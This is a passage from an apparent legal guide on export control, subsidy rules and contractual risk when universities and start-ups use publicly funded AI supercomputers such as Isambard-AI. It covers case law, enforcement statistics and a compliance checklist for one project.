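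Many American universities bought their computing clusters partly with federal grants, and government-wide grant rules restrict what they can charge for using them. While the government retains an interest in grant-funded equipment, a university may not use it to sell services for less than private companies charge for equivalent ones, unless a statute allows it. Rates at specialised facilities, including computing centres, may not discriminate between federal and other work and should recover only the cost of the service.

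These two rules can conflict. If an hour of compute costs a university $1.50 and the commercial price is $3, charging an outside company at cost would undercut the market. Universities usually solve this by charging companies more than their own researchers. Since 1983, the NSF has also told its grantees that they should not use instruments it funded to compete directly with private firms.

In the United States, a cloud company that loses a customer to a cheap university cluster cannot bring a subsidy case, although it could in Britain or the EU. It can complain to the funding agency, whose auditors may disallow costs charged to the grant. In practice, the university therefore risks a dispute over its grant, and the company that bought the cheap hours normally keeps them.

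### When free compute is a subsidy in trade law

A third definition, in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, applies to governments in both the European Union and the United States. Under the agreement, a subsidy exists if a government or public body makes a financial contribution that confers a benefit. Financial contributions include providing goods or services "other than general infrastructure". A service confers a benefit if the government provides it for less than adequate remuneration, judged by market conditions in that country.

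Free GPU hours for a company fit this definition quite well. In the dispute over American support for Boeing, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that NASA had provided a financial contribution through payments and access to its facilities, equipment and employees. A supercomputer is a research facility much like a wind tunnel. An operator could argue that a machine open to everyone is general infrastructure, but that argument is difficult to make for schemes that select applicants and reserve free hours for AI start-ups.

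The agreement restricts only subsidies that are specific to certain companies, industries or regions. A scheme open to all small firms on objective criteria would probably not be specific, while one for AI companies might be. The agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exports or on using domestic goods instead of imports, which would include a compute award that required a start-up to sell abroad. Other specific subsidies can be challenged only if they harm another member's interests, for example by taking sales from its producers.

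A partial exemption for research once covered up to 75% of the cost of industrial research and 50% of early development. It lapsed at the end of 1999, so a research purpose no longer protects an award.

Two limits keep most public compute out of trade disputes. First, the agreement covers trade in goods, so it can apply to a turbine manufacturer that uses free hours to design blades, but not to a company that uses them to build a subscription chatbot, which is a service. The WTO has no comparable subsidy rules for services. Second, the definition of a subsidy mentions government purchases of goods but not of services, which may help the gigafactories. The panel in the Boeing case read this as excluding purchases of services, but the Appellate Body set that interpretation aside without deciding the point.

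An importing country can impose an extra duty to offset a subsidy if the subsidised goods harm its own industry and the subsidy is worth at least 1% of the goods' value. Suppose a blade manufacturer with annual sales of €200 million receives one million free GPU hours worth €3 million. The subsidy is 1.5% of sales if it is attributed to a single year, but only 0.3% a year if it is spread over the five years in which the company sells the resulting design.

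## Who is responsible, and how institutions comply

Export control law applies to anyone who sends a controlled item or provides prohibited assistance. Subsidy control law places most duties on the authority that makes the award. The contracts behind Isambard-AI put most of the financial risk on the user institution, but they cannot change who has broken the law.

### The contracts behind an Isambard-AI account

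UKRI's grant terms, which the University of Bristol reproduces, bind the university as operator. It must check the partners that help it build and run the machine, tell UKRI about other public money for the same costs, and open its financial records to inspection. UKRI can ask for information about results for seven years after the grant ends. Bristol deals with users' research projects through its access terms.

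Under the grant terms, UKRI and Bristol are also each responsible for ensuring that the users they each approve make every reasonable effort to publish useful results and avoid private gain. UKRI is therefore responsible for the conduct of the start-ups it selects, even though this rule is poorly suited to start-ups.

Four clauses in the University of Bristol's access terms move risk to the user institution:

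- **Responsibility.** The institution is "wholly responsible" for complying with US and UK export control, for both its project's output and the people it lets onto the machine.
- **Warranty.** It guarantees that its due-diligence answers are accurate. If a project leader fails to mention a partner's military work, the institution has broken the contract even if the leader did not know about it.
- **Indemnity.** It covers Bristol's liability and costs when a third party brings a claim over the institution's use of the machine or its breach of the terms.
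- **Cap.** Bristol limits most of its own liability to £1,000. The terms set no limit on what the user institution may owe.

The Leeds company would receive GPU hours worth perhaps £18,000 to £30,000 and accept unlimited liability in return. If a data owner sued Bristol over photographs that the company had uploaded without permission, and the case cost Bristol £200,000, the company could owe Bristol the full amount. Bristol would normally owe the company nothing if it lost the company's data.

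Bristol's terms require the person accepting them to have authority to bind their employer, which few doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers have. In English law, a person who wrongly claims this authority can be personally liable for the resulting loss. A university can avoid this by having its contracts office approve the terms once and tell staff that they may accept them.

### What the clauses cannot shift

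| Event | Who answers in law | What the contract changes |
|---|---|---|
| A university researcher emails a controlled file from Isambard-AI to India | The researcher and the university | Bristol can close accounts and recover its losses |
| Bristol sends controlled source code of its own to a user abroad | Bristol | Little, because Bristol made the export |
| Bristol sells retired GPUs to a restricted buyer | Bristol | Nothing |
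| Bristol's staff knowingly help a foreign weapons project | Bristol, its staff and probably the user | It may settle who pays third parties |
| UKRI awards more free hours than the rules allow | UKRI, though the company may have to repay | Little |

The warranty is most useful to Bristol as evidence. Several end-use controls depend on what a person knew, and a user's false answer helps show that Bristol did not know of a weapons purpose. The answer helps much less if Bristol's staff ignored obvious warning signs.

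The indemnity probably does not cover a fine for Bristol's own offence. It applies to third-party claims, and a prosecution may not count as one. English courts are also reluctant to let an offender recover a penalty from someone else. In 2010 the Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain Safeway recover a competition penalty from its own former directors and employees.

The £1,000 cap does not cover all liability. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and any other exclusion of negligence liability in its standard terms must be reasonable. A court would probably consider that the user paid nothing to use the machine. Bristol's terms state that some liability cannot be excluded, and they set a separate limit for personal data.

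Bristol also makes users promise to comply with the Subsidy Control Act, but the Act's main duties fall on public authorities. In practice, the promise requires a company to give accurate information about its size and earlier subsidies.

### A working compliance programme

A university whose staff use public AI compute can base its compliance programme on the seven elements in the European Commission's 2021 recommendation for research organisations: commitment from senior management, clear responsibilities, training, a screening procedure, audits, record-keeping, and physical and information security.

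A named officer must be able to stop a transfer without the project leader's permission. The officer needs to be told about people joining the institution as well as about files. Norway's guidance for universities, HK-dir's *Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, requires an export control assessment when an institution recruits scientific staff, hosts guest researchers or admits students to certain doctoral courses.

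**Classification records.** For each sensitive item, the officer keeps a page listing the control-list entries checked, the technical limit, the result, who decided, and the date, which matters because the lists change. The Espoo steel group's page would show that 60 of its 4,000 records exceed the limit in entry 1C216.

American universities write a **technology control plan** for each project that handles controlled material. The plan lists the controlled items, who may open them, where they are stored, and what happens when a member leaves or a visitor arrives. Everyone allowed to open them signs it. For the steel group, the plan would name the colleagues who may open the 60 records and forbid copies on laptops that leave the EU.

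A traveller should ask the export control officer before the trip, which would have taken the student who went to Tbilisi one email. The officer checks the destination, the files on the laptop and the operator's own location rule.

Operators rely on project leaders to vouch for their teams, so leaders need training before they add anyone to a project. If all staff were trained only once a year, many three-month compute projects would start and finish between sessions.

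A company's subsidy file contains the offer letter, the price per GPU hour, its firm-size calculation, a list of earlier awards, and timesheets for its share of the costs. The company should also log what each block of GPU hours was used for, so that if it misused a quarter of them, it could show that the rest were used properly.

**Records.** The minimum periods differ:

| Record | Keep for at least |
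|---|---|
| Dual-use exports, UK | Three years from the end of the calendar year |
| Dual-use exports, EU | Five years from the end of the calendar year |
| Exports under the EAR | Five years |
| Minimal financial assistance, UK recipient | Three years from the award |
| Small aid and block-exempted aid, EU authorities | Ten years |

A university with partners in several countries will find it easier to keep everything for ten years than to sort its files by regime.

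### How long licences take

A British exporter can use three main kinds of licence. A standard individual licence covers a specified item, quantity and recipient. An open individual licence covers many shipments, usually for up to five years, and suits a project that exchanges dozens of controlled checkpoints with one partner. An open general licence is available to anyone who registers and meets its conditions.

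In June 2026 the UK government merged two older licences into one general licence and added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026). The government expects this to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year.

| Licence | Recent speed |
|---|---|
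| UK standard individual, new online system | 66% within 20 working days, 92% within 60 |
| UK standard individual, old online system | 55% within 20 working days, 78% within 60 |
| UK open individual | 33% (new system) or 67% (old system) within 60 days |
| US licences | 62 days on average |

The British figures cover January to March 2026 and come from the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). The American average is for 2025 and comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Both cover all exporters, most of whom ship familiar goods. An application to export a trained model would raise less familiar questions and could well take longer.

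If a licence takes 60 working days, a Gateway project that finds out in its second week that it needs one will receive it after its GPU hours expire.

The Export Control Joint Unit refused only 4% of standard licences in that quarter. It attributes the recent rise in refusals mainly to the addition of China to the military end-use control in 2022, but it issued 622 permanent standard licences for China in 2025, second only to the United States. A university may therefore be able to get a licence for a Chinese partner, though the figures do not show how university applications fared.

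A foreign researcher who joins a project in Britain may also need an ATAS certificate. According to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), officials approved 4,371 researchers in 2025 and refused 346, about 7% of the total.

### Do compliance programmes work?

There seems to be no good published survey of how well university compliance programmes prevent breaches. The closest British evidence comes from inspections of licence holders in general. Inspectors visit holders of open licences and holders of standard licences who send technology electronically, and these holders can include universities.

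The UK Government reports 383 compliance checks in 2025, 41% more than in 2024. Among sites checked for the first time, inspectors found 24% non-compliant and only 33% fully compliant. Typical faults were missing paperwork and exports of items, or to destinations, that the licence did not cover.

Inspectors revisit non-compliant sites, usually within six to eight months. Of the 60 sites they revisited in 2025, 47 were compliant or had only minor errors, and five were still non-compliant. This suggests that inspection followed by correction improves compliance, at least for a while, although there was no comparison group and a company that knows when inspectors will probably return has a strong reason to tidy its files. The checks also concern exporters who already know they need a licence, whereas a university's bigger problem is probably researchers who have never heard of export control.

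### After a suspected breach

Suppose the materials group working with the Leeds company finds that a colleague sent controlled composite data to a laboratory in India without a licence. The group should stop further transfers and preserve the emails and login records, because deleting them would look like concealment. The officer then classifies the data and checks whether any licence or exemption applied. If none did, the university normally discloses the breach to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which enforces export controls. If the data came from an American partner, the university may also need to disclose the breach to BIS.

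HMRC received 267 voluntary disclosures in 2025, according to the UK Government. It sent 212 warning letters and 95 letters closing a case without action. Some of these letters probably concerned disclosures from earlier years. HMRC also made four settlement offers, totalling about £4.3 million, which allow exporters to pay instead of facing possible prosecution. Most exporters who disclose a breach can therefore expect a letter rather than a settlement offer.

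The operator may suspend access before any authority acts. In Bristol's access terms, "you" means the whole institution. Read literally, the terms could let Bristol suspend every account at a university because of one group's breach. Bristol would probably not go that far, but a university with many projects on the machine should ask for suspensions to apply only to the project involved.

Under Finland's 2024 export control act, the national centre, CSC, must tell the Ministry for Foreign Affairs if it has reason to suspect that someone is using its services in breach of export restrictions or sanctions. If it suspects a crime, it must also tell the police. Users and staff must report suspected breaches to CSC. In Sweden, NAISS says only that it may report a suspicion, but its list of possible recipients includes the Swedish Security Service and authorities in the user's home country.

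The Finnish rule is hard to apply to automatic monitoring. Most alerts from a classifier would be false, so an alert alone should not count as a reason to suspect anyone. But if CSC asks the user first, it warns any user who is breaking the law.

Bristol's grant terms have a narrower reporting rule. The university must tell UKRI within a month if it decides to investigate misconduct by its own staff or by third parties working on the machine. The rule does not cover misconduct in users' research projects.

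**Penalties.** In Britain, knowingly evading export controls can lead to ten years in prison. Both British convictions between 2021 and 2025 were for a lesser offence that does not require intent. In 2022 a court fined the chemicals supplier VWR International £660 plus costs for sending four kilograms of a controlled chemical to Pakistan. In 2024 EDM Limited had to pay £80,000 for exporting military training equipment to Qatar. HMRC had ten criminal investigations open in 2025, four of which were awaiting trial.

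American enforcement is much heavier. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, and a person who deliberately breaks the EAR can face 20 years in prison. EU countries set their own penalties, but since 2024 an EU directive has required them to treat some sanctions breaches involving dual-use items as crimes even when the person was only seriously negligent.

**Recovery of a subsidy.** The recipient repays an unlawful subsidy, even if the authority made the mistake. In the EU, it also owes compound interest from the day it received the aid. Suppose a start-up received GPU hours worth €600,000 in 2021 without a valid exemption, and the rate is 4%. After five years it owes:

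€600,000 × 1.04⁵ ≈ €730,000

The operator that ran the jobs does not share the bill unless it kept part of the benefit.

### Cases involving universities

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) case is the best-known European export control prosecution. In late 2018 and early 2019, a German-Iranian professor let four Iranian doctoral students use a scanning electron microscope without a licence. Norway, unlike the EU, controls some transfers of knowledge to foreigners inside the country, so the case did not depend on anything crossing a border.

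*Norway jails researcher who let Iranians use microscope* (Times Higher Education, 2022) describes how the Norwegian University of Science and Technology found out about the professor's visitors. A colleague complained that the laboratory was too busy, and managers then barred the professor and called the police. He had told senior staff about three of the four visitors. In November 2022 Oslo District Court sentenced him to eight months in prison. It would have given him a year, but reduced the sentence because his department had "deficient routines", including unclear rules on who could use the microscope.

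The appeal court acquitted him, finding the use exempt because it was basic research and the relevant knowledge was already public (*How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, Issues in Science and Technology). The proceedings took four years and ended his academic career. A short record of why those exemptions applied, written before the students arrived, might have spared him much of this.

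The acquittal did not make Norwegian universities less cautious. A witness at the appeal said that everything now went through NTNU's head of security, and a professor in Bergen said that a colleague had waited almost a year for a licence to hire a Chinese researcher. These are individual accounts from an article that argues for abolishing the dual-use concept, but they agree with Mondaq's *Dual Use, Double Risk*, which was written by lawyers. *Dual Use, Double Risk* adds that in late 2025 the government amended the regulations to exempt basic research and transfers inside Norway to citizens of EU, European Economic Area and NATO countries.

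Institutions can also break the law by being too cautious. The Norwegian research institute NORCE twice refused to hire a man of Russian origin, although its committee had ranked him first in the initial competition. By the second refusal he was a Norwegian citizen. UNN's *Norwegian institute denied a Russian applicant a job twice* (2026) reports that Norway's Discrimination Tribunal awarded him 25,000 kroner. The tribunal accepted that security can justify different treatment, but found that NORCE had not assessed the risk of employing him in that particular job when it first refused him.

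American authorities have mostly settled with universities. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Settles Alleged Export Control Violations with Indiana University* (2024), the university admitted 42 unlicensed shipments of fruit flies to 16 countries. The flies carried a gene for part of the toxin ricin and were harmless. At the maximum of $364,992 per violation, the fine could have reached:

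42 × $364,992 ≈ $15.3 million

Indiana paid no penalty because it had disclosed the shipments and cooperated. It had to train its administrators and give two presentations about the case. BIS also imposed a one-year ban on exporting certain items but suspended it.

Princeton University paid $54,000 to settle a case about 37 unlicensed shipments of animal pathogens between 2013 and 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security valued at about $27,000 in total. The follow-up work can cost more than a fine of that size. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty, Audit Requirement Imposed on University for Unlicensed Exports* describes an American university that had to complete audits of its export compliance and two reports, a year apart, on its improvements.

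Individuals can fare much worse. John Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from a US Air Force drone project. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. His work was defence research under the ITAR and he knew about the restrictions, so the exemptions that protected the Norwegian professor did not help him.

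None of these cases concerned AI compute, and no authority appears to have penalised a university for giving someone access to an AI supercomputer. In the nearest large case, a university was the customer. In 2025 the software company Cadence agreed to a $95 million BIS penalty for supplying chip-design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List and bought them under the name "Central South CAD Center". An operator that screens only the name on an application could also supply a listed institution that uses another name.

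### A checklist for one project

The Leeds company and the university's materials group plan to apply for 10,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI. After the project, the university wants to send some of its carbon-fibre data to a laboratory in India. The dates are for 2027 and assume that UKRI decides within three weeks and that a licence takes 60 working days.

| Date | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Name one person for export control and one for subsidy records. Have both organisations approve Bristol's access terms. | Both |
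| 13 January | Add up public support received since 1 April 2024 and check the firm's size under the scheme UKRI uses. | Company |
| 18 January | Classify the carbon-fibre data, move controlled files to a restricted folder and apply for the licence for India. | University |
| 20 January | Ask UKRI and Bristol in writing whether the company may sell a service based on the model, and whether it must publish the weights. | Company |
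| 25 January | Screen the team and submit the application with full project costs. Do not start training before this. | Both |
| 15 February | Check the offer letter for the price per GPU hour, the support ratio and the subsidy notice, and file it. | Company |
| 1 March | Accept the terms through an authorised person. Train the users, and give accounts only to employees named on the award. | Both |
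| Every month | Log GPU hours, staff costs, new team members and planned trips abroad. | Project leader |
| 14 April | Expect the licence decision. Send nothing to India before it arrives. | University |
| 10 May | Test whether the model reveals controlled manufacturing details. Keep 2,000 GPU hours in reserve for retraining. | University |
| 28 May | Copy the results off the machine, which has no backups, and delete controlled files. | Both |
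| 31 May | The allocation ends. | |
| 30 June | Release the weights if they passed the test. Record who decided and why. | Both |

The partners test the model three weeks before the allocation ends so that they can still retrain it without the controlled files. If they tested it in June, they would have to pay for the extra GPU hours.

A standard licence would not solve the problem, because it covers a specified recipient and an open release has none. If the retrained model still reveals a controlled process, the partners should keep the weights private and apply for licences to send them to particular recipients abroad. A decision on an application made on 1 June could take until 24 August.
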